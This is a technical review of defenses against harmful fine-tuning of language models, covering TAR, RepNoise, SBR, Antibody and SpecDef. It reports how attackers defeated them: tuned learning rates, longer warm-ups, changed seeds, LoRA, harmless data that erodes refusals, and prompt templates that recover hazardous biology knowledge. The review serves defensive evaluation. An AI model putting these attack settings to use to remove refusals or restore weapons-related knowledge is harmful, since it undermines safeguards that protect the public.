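SDD and SEAM link harmful learning to a loss of ability without simulating an attack:

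A(w) + K(w)

where K is a term that creates the link. In SEAM, K is the cosine similarity between the gradient of the harmful error and the gradient of the error on harmless tasks. A small harmful step of size η changes the harmless-task error by about −η∇C·∇h. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, this change is positive, and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it learns harmful ones. SDD trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions, so that later harmful training should damage its ability to follow instructions.

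The developer creates all of these properties before release, and nothing maintains them afterward. Continued training can move the weights to a point where the harmful gradient is large again, or where the model can learn harmful behavior without losing ability. A higher learning rate moves them there in fewer steps.

Developers also can't simply make the margins larger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that Vaccine's perturbation size and Booster's simulated step both need careful tuning, and that poor choices can make the defense fail or destabilize its training.

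### Simulating a longer attack

If defenses fail because they prepare for too short an attack, simulating a longer one should help. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests this with a defense called PATCHER. The developer trains a copy of the model on harmful data for hundreds of steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. The developer then trains the original model to give safe answers with and without δ added. Reusing the same δ for up to 1,000 steps keeps the compute needed for long simulated attacks manageable.

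The paper also derives a limit on the error in the defender's training signal. For plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, the relative error is at most about

η × [aT + b(T − S)]

where T is the length of the real attack, S is the length of the simulated one, and a and b depend on the shape of the losses. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term remains even when S equals T, and both grow with the learning rate.

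The experiments fit this analysis reasonably well. Simulating attacks of 50 steps gave weak protection, simulating 300 steps gave much more, and further increases helped less. In the main test, the attacker fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, using 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems. The defended model then complied with 18.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, compared with 56.0% for the model given ordinary safety training. Models defended with Booster, Vaccine and TAR did no better, complying with 57.4%, 72.6% and 91.2%.

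PATCHER therefore withstood an attack nearly seven times longer than the one it simulated, at the same learning rate. It was much less effective when the attacker used harmful data from a different source. After training on Toxic-DPO, the PATCHER model complied with 71.4% of the AdvBench prompts, compared with 76.1% for a model given ordinary safety training.

### Staying close to the original weights

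Some defenses instead keep the model close to its original weights during fine-tuning, on the assumption that this will keep it safe. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance from its starting weights.

| | Step 60 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original weights | 0.90 | 0.88 |
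| Harmful score | 8 | 73 |

The model became very harmful without moving any farther from its starting point. If the test had stopped at step 60, the penalty would have looked highly effective.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights that start at (0, 0), and training first moves them to (0.9, 0). If training then moves them to (0, 0.9), their distance from the start is still 0.9, but they are about 1.27 away from their previous position. The weights can therefore keep changing while staying within a limit on distance from the start, and in a real model they can move in billions of directions.

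A distance limit is safe only if it is smaller than the distance to the nearest harmful model. In this experiment that distance was below 0.9, while ordinary training on 500 SST2 examples moved the weights by more than 2. A limit tight enough to block the harmful training might therefore also keep the model from learning the customer's task. The evidence for this is incomplete because training without a penalty may move the weights farther than the task requires, and Lu and colleagues used only one penalty strength.

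These results weaken the case for Lisa, which limits how far the model moves only within each phase of training, so the model can drift farther over a long run. AsFT has a similar problem if its penalty works mainly by limiting all movement.

Limiting changes in the activations did not preserve safety either. With a penalty on activation changes at every layer, the average change stayed near 35 between steps 120 and 480, but the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. LDIFS depends on this kind of penalty, and Vaccine prepares the model for activation changes.

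Lu and colleagues also tested whether a defense could work by blocking only a few harmful directions. They restricted each LoRA update to a single randomly chosen input direction and trained only the output side. All eight random choices produced harmful scores above 65, and the resulting updates were almost orthogonal to one another. Each choice still left thousands of trainable numbers in every matrix, so it covered many directions in weight space rather than one. But the result suggests that a defense can't block every harmful direction by listing a few of them.

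### Fixing the final hidden state

Lu and colleagues' own defense, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), restricts what reaches the model's output instead of its weights. A language model scores each possible next token t by multiplying its final hidden state by a vector for that token:

score(t) = h · v_t

If the final hidden state after a harmful prompt stays the same, so do the scores, whatever has changed inside the network. During fine-tuning, SBR therefore adds a penalty for changes in this state on a few harmful "anchor" prompts:

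total loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h₀(x) is the state in the original aligned model. The main experiments used eight anchor prompts and λ = 50.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks with 10% harmful data, for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With the SBR defense, the model's average harmful score was 5.7, compared with 70.7 with no defense, and task accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 points. Lisa scored 52.5, Booster 62.3 and Vaccine 62.5. In a longer run on SST2, the earlier defenses passed a harmful score of 30 within ten epochs, while SBR stayed below 30 for all 50.

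When the researchers applied the penalty at layer 30 instead of layer 32, the final layer, the harmful score was 55.9 instead of 5.8. Two unrestricted layers were enough for the model to recover most of its harmful behavior, which is further evidence against protecting only the middle of a network.

SBR also works on prompts other than its anchors, which is more surprising. A single anchor prompt reduced the harmful score to about 6. Lu and colleagues explain this by showing that harmful prompts produce final states close to the anchor's, at an average squared distance of 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts all came from SST2, which asks for a one-word sentiment label, so they would probably look different from ordinary questions anyway. Harmless questions on sensitive topics would be a better comparison.

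SBR's penalty also applies only to the state from which the model produces the first token of its answer, so it doesn't directly constrain the rest of the answer. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on harmful data. The model still gave a refusal opening a probability of at least 0.9 on 32 prompts, but on 22 of them it began to refuse and then wrote harmful content.

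They also tested SBR and other defenses against a harsher attack, which trained on 300 examples, all harmful, for 600 steps at a LoRA learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, twenty times the rate in Lu and colleagues' tests. Undefended models complied with 95.1% of harmful coding requests on average. Of the five existing defenses tested, which included SBR, Lisa and Vaccine, the best still allowed about 47%, so SBR allowed at least that much. The higher learning rate may explain this result, but so may the entirely harmful data or the different prompts.

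Tian and colleagues' own defense, SafeHold, reduced the figure to 23.1%. It keeps the model's first-token probabilities close to their original values on eight harmful prompts and trains the model to produce a complete refusal to each. This is a large improvement in a difficult test, but the models still complied with almost a quarter of the requests.

Both SBR and SafeHold act during fine-tuning, so only a provider that controls the training run can enforce them.

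### Antibody over more epochs and at higher learning rates

Antibody acts both before and during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the provider looks for weights around which harmful training makes little immediate progress, by adding to the alignment loss a multiple of

S(w) = h(w) − min over ‖u − w‖ ≤ ρ of h(u)

This is the largest possible drop in the harmful error within a distance ρ of the current weights. Like Booster, the method estimates it with a single harmful step. Another term trains the model to keep refusing after such a step.

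During fine-tuning, the provider gives each example in a batch its own weight. The weight depends on how likely the current model finds the customer's answer compared with a standard refusal:

r = log [p(answer) / p(refusal)]

weight = eʳ / (sum of eʳ over the batch)

An aligned model assigns a relatively high probability to a refusal after a harmful prompt, so harmful examples get low weights. In a batch of two, a harmless example with r = 2 would get a weight of 0.98, and a harmful one with r = −2 would get 0.02.

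*Antibody* reports that its defense had a harmful score of 1.2 after 20 epochs in the default test (Llama-2-7B, GSM8K and 20% harmful data), compared with 23.9 without a defense. Accuracy was also higher, at 15.1% instead of 10.9%. The paper also reports that the defense's harmful score stayed below 10 as training went from 10 to 100 epochs (about 6,250 steps), while Booster's rose substantially.

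The result depends on the task. After 100 epochs on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Antibody's harmful score was 24.2, compared with 11.4 for Lisa and 39.5 without a defense. Each method was run only once, but Antibody's run shows that its score doesn't reliably stay below 10 for 100 epochs.

The weighting scheme may also explain why Antibody begins to fail at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a limitation the paper acknowledges. At a low rate, the model still recognizes harmful examples from one step to the next, so additional epochs mostly train it on harmless data. At a high rate, a few early steps may make refusals less likely. Harmful examples then get larger weights, which makes refusals even less likely.

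The weights in each batch always add up to 1, so if every example is harmful, the scheme can only shift influence from one harmful example to another. The reported tests used at most 25% harmful data, so they don't show how Antibody would do against the attacks of Zloczower and colleagues or Tian and colleagues, which use only harmful data.

People who download open weights would get only the part of Antibody that acts before fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the flatness term alone gave a harmful score of 13.0, and adding the weighting scheme reduced it to 4.4. A related test combined Booster with Antibody's refusal term, followed by ordinary fine-tuning that the defender did not control. The protection again wore off as training continued. The harmful score rose from 5.3 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples to 48.5 with 2,500, which was slightly worse than Booster alone.

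### Epochs and learning rates across these tests

The number of epochs is a poor guide to how far the model can move, even when comparing 50 or 100 epochs with three. The table below gives the most that Adam could move each trained LoRA parameter in five of these runs.

| Run | Steps | Learning rate | LoRA scale α | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier defenses, lowest rate, 3 epochs | 3,375 | 10⁻⁵ (peak) | 32 | 0.017 |
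| Six earlier defenses, highest rate, 3 epochs | 3,375 | 10⁻⁴ (peak) | 32 | 0.17 |
| SBR, 50 epochs | about 1,560 | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 0.016 |
| Antibody, 100 epochs | about 6,250 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 0.06 |
| SafeHold and its rivals, 2 epochs | 600 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 32 | 0.12 |

By this measure, SBR's longest test was about as demanding as the mildest attack by Zloczower and colleagues. The two-epoch attack by Tian and colleagues allowed more than seven times as much movement. Differences in α widen the gap. With Antibody's α of 4, the earliest updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ are about as large as those at 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ with an α of 32. Adjusted for α, the rate at which Antibody began to fail is therefore close to the lowest that Zloczower and colleagues used.

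Booster's results show that the learning rate alone is a poor predictor of whether a defense preserves safety. Both *Safety Anchor* and *Antibody* tested Booster on GSM8K with 1,000 examples, 20 epochs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Its harmful score was 71.5 in *Safety Anchor*, no better than with no defense, but 9.1 in *Antibody*, even though *Antibody* used twice as much harmful data. The papers fine-tuned different models, and *Safety Anchor* used an α four times larger.

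## Claims of resistance counted in training steps

Developers often describe the strength of a defense for open-weight models by how many fine-tuning steps it withstands, but that number means little unless they also report the learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked a TAR-defended model at several learning rates. The defense still worked after 510 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶ but failed after about 66 steps at 10⁻⁵, so a developer could honestly report either figure.

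### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

TAR mainly aims to stop a model from regaining hazardous knowledge, a different goal from keeping it refusing harmful requests. The developer first applies unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. TAR's version pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward random vectors, much as RepNoise does.

Fine-tuning can undo most of the effect of unlearning alone. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), who introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing would score 25%, and the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on the biology questions. Unlearning lowered that score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to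 about 60% on average.

TAR therefore adds a second stage of 750 rounds of simulated attacks. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, then updates the original weights to preserve ordinary abilities and to give the attacked copy's predictions on hazardous text high entropy, meaning the copy spreads its probability evenly over the possible next words. Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the attacked copy would require differentiating through all 64 steps, so TAR treats the attack's change to the weights as a constant.

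The simulated attacks for biology used learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, without a warm-up. TAR's resistance to longer attacks or other learning rates depends on how well training against these simulated attacks generalizes.

### From 5,000 steps to hundreds

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the 2024 version of their paper, but only "hundreds of steps" in a later version with the same title (2025).

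| Biology tests | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance | Up to 5,000 steps | Hundreds of steps |
| Number of attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Length of each attack | 5,000 steps for two, 1,000 for the rest | 500 steps |
| Average score after the attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |

The evidence that TAR resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning was weak from the start. Only two of the 28 attacks ran that long, and both used learning rates that were already in the simulated attacks from TAR's training.

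Tamirisa and colleagues shortened the claim after an outside team found that TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks varied with the order of the training data. Tamirisa's team then found that a widely used software library had been overriding their random seeds, so their test attacks had presented the data only in orders that had already occurred during TAR's own training. They fixed the problem and repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different data orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, then the runs diverged.

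They also found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained much of the material TAR was supposed to remove. They cleaned the data and trained new models, so the two versions of the paper test different TAR models.

The average score rose in the later version even though the attacks had at most half as many steps. Retraining probably doesn't fully explain the rise. Two simpler unlearning methods had the same scores before the attacks in both versions, but their averages after the attacks rose from 60.1% to 65.8% and from 57.2% to 66.0%. The later attacks therefore seem to have been stronger.

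Even the 500-step claim doesn't hold at every learning rate. The standard attack left the biology score at 25% at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, the rates used in the simulated attacks, but raised it to 60% at 2 × 10⁻⁶. A lower rate normally makes an attack weaker, so a developer who assumed the highest rate was the hardest test would have missed this failure. TAR's chemistry and cybersecurity models did withstand the lower rate, with scores between 25% and 30%.

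The defense also failed against other attacks, which scored well above the average of 35.2%. LoRA attacks raised the score to 68% and 62%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. Attacks that repeatedly lowered and then reset the learning rate reached 53% and 52%. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the highest of these scores matters more than the average.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model to preserve them and attacked it for ten epochs on 541 harmful conversations, which is about 170 steps at their usual batch size. Jailbreak prompts then succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before the attacks, they had succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary one (14.7%).

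### Seeds, schedules and other small changes

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an outside team, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), tested the published TAR and RepNoise models. They started from the original attacks and changed a few details at a time. Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 measurements of how fine-tuning weakens refusals.

| What changed | RepNoise | TAR |
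|---|---|---|
| Random seed | At 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most successful of five attacks made the model about as harmful as the undefended one | The most successful of five runs passed 60% for each of three attacks; the original results were about 25%, 45% and 25% |
| Training program | Attacks worked more consistently | Attacks worked more consistently |
| Schedule | Not tested | An attack that sometimes failed became reliable |
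| Prompt template | Not tested | The score rose from about 25% to over 45% without any training (first published model only) |
| Fine-tuning data | 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behavior | Biology text that TAR was meant to preserve restored much of the hazardous knowledge |

The strongest evidence against claims counted in steps is that results varied between seeds even when the learning rate and number of steps stayed the same. The original RepNoise evaluation never shuffled its training data and always chose the model's most likely next word, so every repetition gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the published result fell within the range of their five runs, but some of those runs gave much worse results.

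The change of training program mattered partly because the original RepNoise code mistakenly trained the model to predict padding, the filler that makes all the examples in a batch equally long, which probably weakened the attack. In the original evaluation, 75.3% of the test examples had also appeared in the data for the defense and the attack. Qi and colleagues kept that overlap in their main comparison so that their results would be comparable with the original ones.

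The schedule result shows that an attack can succeed while moving the weights less. Both TAR attacks ran for 1,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The original attack warmed up for 30 steps and then held the rate constant, while the new one warmed up for 100 steps and then lowered the rate along a cosine curve. The sum of the learning rates limits how far each weight can move, to about 0.020 in the original attack and 0.010 in the new one, which was more reliable.

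Qi and colleagues attribute this to the first few training steps. With the original schedule, the gradients became extremely large and the loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model too badly for it to recover the hazardous knowledge. A longer warm-up kept the early updates small, and the loss then fell smoothly. TAR may therefore protect a model largely by making the start of training unstable, and a longer warm-up removes much of that protection. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen TAR's entropy loss partly because an earlier kind of loss disrupted only the first few steps of an attack.

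For the template result, Qi and colleagues tested the first TAR model without further fine-tuning. They put the WMDP questions in Llama-3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the chosen answer from the model's full reply. The model scored above 45%. Its low score on the standard test had come partly from how the questions were presented, so the knowledge was available after zero training steps.

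The second TAR model, trained on the cleaned data, didn't have this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

The results with harmless data suggest that neither defense had removed the harmful behavior it targeted. The 100 examples that broke RepNoise contained no harmful questions or answers from which the model could have relearned that behavior. That attack took about 50 steps, whereas the RepNoise paper reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after about 2,500 steps of training on harmful data (10,000 examples at a batch size of four).

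Qi and colleagues compare claims about defenses with the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim of resistance to 5,000 steps includes an equivalent of the time limit but not of the set of tools.

### TAR, RepNoise and Deep Ignorance at five learning rates

Domenic Rosati and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much a step count depends on the learning rate. They fine-tuned ten defended models to recover hazardous biology knowledge, using AdamW at five learning rates and three random seeds. The comparison includes RepNoise, an earlier defense whose development Rosati led.

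Each cell below gives the average number of steps until the model scored above 0.6 on the WMDP biology questions, followed by its average final score in parentheses. A run that never reached 0.6 stopped after 510 steps, so "510 (0.307)" means the attack had not succeeded by then.

| Model | Score before attack | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 0.482 | 93 (0.607) | 30 (0.651) | 20 (0.618) | 20 (0.629) | 10 (0.609) |
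| RepNoise | 0.325 | 510 (0.468) | 40 (0.629) | 30 (0.616) | 30 (0.627) | 33 (0.650) |
| TAR | 0.290 | 510 (0.307) | 126 (0.609) | 76 (0.620) | 66 (0.638) | 66 (0.618) |
| Deep Ignorance | 0.408 | – | – | – | 510 (0.476) | 126 (0.618) |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, seven of the nine defenses tested had not failed after 510 steps. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, all ten defenses tested failed within about 126 steps. Testing only at the lowest rate would have made most of these defenses look durable.

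TAR's result at 10⁻⁶ may be due to the test ending too soon. At the three middle learning rates, the learning rate times the number of steps TAR took to pass 0.6 was nearly the same: 0.00063, 0.00061 and 0.00066. The run at 10⁻⁶ ended just short of that, at 0.00051. If the pattern continued, the model would have passed 0.6 after roughly 630 steps. This is an extrapolation, and the score had barely risen by step 510, so the attack might have needed much longer.

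RepNoise doesn't follow the same pattern. It failed after 40 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which sum to 0.0002, but was still at 0.468 after more than twice that total at 10⁻⁶. Many small steps can therefore be less effective at breaking a defense than fewer, larger ones, even when their learning rates add up to more.

At learning rates above 10⁻⁶, TAR made the attack take three to seven times as many steps as on the undefended model at the same rate. For RepNoise, the factor was about 1.5 or less at the three middle rates and about three at the highest. Even these ratios may overstate the defenses' effect, because the undefended model started closer to 0.6.

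The undefended model's starting score is surprisingly low. Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5% for the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the two teams probably asked or scored the questions differently. In some of the early steps, the models may have learned the expected answer format rather than any biology.

The two teams also disagree about TAR at higher learning rates. Tamirisa and colleagues found that it withstood 500 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, while Rosati and colleagues broke it in about 66 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The teams used different versions of Llama. Learning rate and step count also don't fully describe an attack, and theirs may have differed in data or schedule.

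*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead describes filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns from it. The filtered model lasted longer than any other in the table, although it began with a higher score than TAR or RepNoise. Because it is a different model from Llama, the fair baseline is an unfiltered version of the same model. Rosati and colleagues give no results for learning rates below 10⁻⁵ because that is the lowest rate at which even the unfiltered version learns effectively. The 510 steps that the filtered model withstood at 10⁻⁵ are therefore weak evidence of resistance.

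### Why curvature limits the learning rate

Rosati and colleagues explain the number of steps an attack needs by two quantities: the distance D from the released weights to weights that do what the attacker wants, and the largest curvature L of the attacker's loss. For gradient descent at its best constant learning rate, the number of steps that guarantees a gradient no larger than ε is about

(L × D / ε)²

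Doubling either the curvature L or the distance D quadruples the guaranteed number of steps. For a faster method on a bowl-shaped loss, the number grows with D and the square root of L.

Curvature matters because it limits the learning rate. Suppose that a model has two weights, x and y, and that the attacker's loss is

½(100x² + y²)

Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. If η is above 0.02, x grows at every step and training diverges. At η = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% a step and takes about 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. High curvature in one direction slows learning in every other direction because it requires a lower learning rate. If the curvature along x were 10,000 instead of 100, the learning rate that brings x to zero in one step would be 0.0001, and y would need about 23,000 steps.

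The learning rate also has a lower limit, which Rosati and colleagues call the smallest effective learning rate. Below it, updates are too small for the model to learn. They report that many language models fail to learn below about 10⁻⁶ with either plain gradient descent or Adam. Rounding is one possible reason. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values near 0.016 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000001 to such a weight leaves it unchanged unless the training program also keeps a more precise copy.

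The attacker's learning rate therefore has an upper limit, above which training diverges, and a lower limit, below which the model doesn't learn. A defense that raises the curvature enough could push the upper limit below the lower one, so that no rate works. Rosati and colleagues argue that increasing the distance D is less promising, because a pretrained model already starts close to good solutions for most tasks.

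High curvature would also explain why TAR withstood a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ but not 2 × 10⁻⁶, and why a longer warm-up defeated it. Where the curvature is very high, a step of ordinary size can overshoot, while a smaller one may not. Large gradients alone would not make the steps large, because Adam rescales the gradients.

The theory's formulas give a number of steps that is enough to guarantee success, so a large number doesn't prove that a particular attack will be slow. They also describe idealized methods rather than Adam, and higher curvature can sometimes speed up training with Adam.

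### SpecDef

SpecDef, the defense that Rosati and colleagues built on this theory, is designed to make fine-tuning diverge at every usable learning rate. Before release, the developer rescales parts of a few layers so that the curvature rises sharply but the model still computes the same function. A multiplier α sets the strength of the change.

SpecDef preserved the model's abilities well. Even with α at one billion, scores on four standard tests changed by no more than one point.

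With α at 10,000, attempts to restore hazardous biology knowledge diverged at all five learning rates and with all three seeds, usually within about ten steps. Rosati and colleagues count a run as diverged once the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has doubled. They count a diverged attack as a failure because the model is no longer useful. A step count of 10 in their results can therefore mean either a very fast success, as for the undefended Llama at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, or a collapse, as for SpecDef, and only the score beside it distinguishes the two.

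Weaker settings of the defense could shorten the attack. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and without a defense the model took 293 steps to pass a harmfulness of 0.6. With α at 1,000, the runs ended after an average of 33 steps with an average harmfulness of 0.674, although at least one of the three had also diverged by the researchers' definition. Only an α of one million made every run diverge at every learning rate tested. On the larger GPT-OSS-20B, trained with LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, an α of 1,000 cut the attack from 580 steps to 16, while an α of 10,000 made every run diverge.

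If a mild version of SpecDef makes a model learn faster at 10⁻⁶, the smallest effective learning rate may be lower for the defended model than for the original. The main sweeps go no lower than 10⁻⁶, so they don't show whether a strongly defended model could learn at smaller rates.

SpecDef slows harmless training as well as harmful training, so it would obstruct a downloader who wanted to fine-tune the model on mathematics. Rosati and colleagues see its main use as preventing accidental misuse. They prove that a deliberate attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training under a broad class of defenses that work by slowing it, including SpecDef.

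## Safer settings for ordinary fine-tuning without a defense

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to learn a task and aren't trying to remove its refusals. For them, a lower learning rate or a larger batch size may prevent much of the damage that defenses are meant to prevent.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety that earlier work blamed on harmless data. Kim, Kwak and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly and Alpaca. Their default was AdamW at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with eight examples on each of two GPUs, or about 900 steps per epoch on Dolly. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient accumulation steps, which add up the gradients of several batches before each update and so act like a larger batch. Runs lasted between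 one and ten epochs, with more epochs for gentler settings to make up for slower learning.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Unsafe answers are the share of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench that the model did not refuse. The judge's rating runs from 1 (safest) to 5. MT-Bench, which GPT-4o also grades, measures general conversational ability on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Data and method | Unsafe answers | Judge's rating | MT-Bench |
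|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 1.59 | 4.46 |
| Dolly, with safety examples added | 4.8% | 1.42 | 4.30 |
| Dolly, best settings | 4.6% | 1.34 | 4.89 |
| Dolly, weight averaging | 2.7% | 1.02 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca, ordinary fine-tuning | 18.5% | 1.63 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca, with safety examples added | 9.8% | 1.55 | 4.97 |
| Alpaca, best settings | 8.1% | 1.34 | 4.67 |
| Alpaca, weight averaging | 3.1% | 1.05 | 5.38 |

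On Dolly, better settings reduced the number of unsafe answers from 83 to 24, about the same as adding safety examples to the training data. They also reduced the share of unsafe answers in other models trained on Dolly, from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3.

The improvement was smaller on harder prompts. Jailbreaks from a collection called WildJailbreak succeeded 49% of the time on the best-tuned Llama model, compared with 58% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen and Phi, they succeeded about two-thirds of the time even with the best settings. Tuning the settings also lowered all three models' scores on harmless prompts from the same collection by five to nine points.

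The choice of data can matter as much as the settings. The model gave no unsafe answers after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another set of harmless instructions, and answered 0.2% of the prompts unsafely after training on 50,000.

### What the safety and ability scores can miss

The drop from 16% to about 5% was measured by keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A model could comply in full, add that the act is illegal, and still be counted as safe. Keyword matching can also count a refusal as unsafe. In one published example, a model tells the user that they can't create fake news, but its answer contains no phrase from the list.

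The best settings were also safer on Dolly by GPT-4o's ratings, but the improvement was smaller. They closed 43% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and a perfect rating of 1, while the number of unsafe answers fell by 71%.

It is also unclear how much the tuned models learned, because MT-Bench tests general ability, not whether a model learned what was in its training data. Fine-tuning on these datasets can lower the score. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, measured 5.40 for Llama-2-7B-Chat before fine-tuning, 3.92 after training on all of Alpaca and 3.36 after Dolly. A model that learned nothing would have kept its score of 5.40. So even when the MT-Bench score is good, gentler settings may have preserved safety by teaching the model less.

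Small differences on MT-Bench may not be meaningful. Kim and colleagues report a score of 3.88 in one table and 4.46 in another for ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, with the same share of unsafe answers in both. That gap is larger than the apparent gain from tuning.

There is some direct evidence that safety is more fragile than general ability. In one experiment, adding random noise to the original model's weights eliminated refusals at a noise level that lowered the MT-Bench score only slightly. A customer who checks only whether the model is still useful could therefore choose a learning rate that is too high to preserve safety.

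### Averaging weights during training

Of the methods in the table, an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights gave the lowest rates of unsafe answers. After each training step, the program updates the average:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

Here η is a constant between 0 and 1, not the learning rate. The average starts at the original model and is meant to keep some of that model's safety while smoothing out sudden changes. Averaging needs no safety data.

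The published averaging formula can't easily explain the results. Kim and colleagues give η as 0.1 in their set-up and 0.25 in the test where they vary it. At 0.25, the current weights make up 75% of the average, the previous step's weights 19% and the step before that 5%. The original model's share is 0.25ᵗ after t steps, or less than one in a million after ten, so the averaged model should be almost identical to the ordinarily fine-tuned one. Yet unsafe answers fell from 16.0% to 2.7%, and even η = 0.01 reduced them to 10.2%.

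One possibility is that the program continues training from the average instead of keeping it as a separate copy. If u is the update at one step, then

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × (old average + u) = old average + (1 − η)u

This is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 0.75, which seems too small a change to explain the result. The program may instead mix in the original weights at every step. With η = 0.25, the model could then never move farther from its starting point than three full updates would take it. That would preserve refusals very well, but the model would hardly learn. The MT-Bench score of 5.38 after fine-tuning on Alpaca would fit a model that barely changed, but the 3.29 on Dolly at η = 0.4 would not, because a stronger pull toward the original weights should have kept the score high.

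Weight averaging usually retains old weights for much longer. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) suggests an η of 0.9999 and an annealing parameter; increasing that parameter acts like lowering the learning rate. Without annealing, the original model would still make up 91% of such an average after 900 steps. In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) point out that averaging steadies fine-tuning but often makes it lag behind ordinary training, because the average still includes old weights. A long average may therefore protect refusals in much the same way as a low learning rate, so a test of it needs to measure how well the model learned the task.

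### Learning rate and batch size on harmless data

Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that the learning rate has a large effect on safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch at two learning rates and four batch sizes. The table shows the share of harmful prompts whose answers received the worst grade. Before fine-tuning, this share was 0.3%.

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
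|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harm at every batch size. Increasing the batch size up to 64 examples reduced harm, and the small differences between 64 and 128 could be due to chance.

Some of the benefit of larger batches probably comes from taking fewer steps, but the number of steps matters less than the learning rate here. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, so one epoch takes about 3,100 steps with batches of 16 and about 390 with batches of 128. The run with 390 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵ did more harm than the run with 3,100 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵, even though the sum of its learning rates over all steps is less than a third as large under the same schedule.

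In a harder case, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on only 100 harmless examples from Dolly, chosen because they had an unusually strong influence on the model. At their usual settings, this raised the model's average harmfulness from 1.18 to 3.71 on a scale of 1 to 5, while 100 random examples raised it only to 1.21. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and leveled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Researchers who compared only 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ on such data could wrongly conclude that the learning rate doesn't matter.

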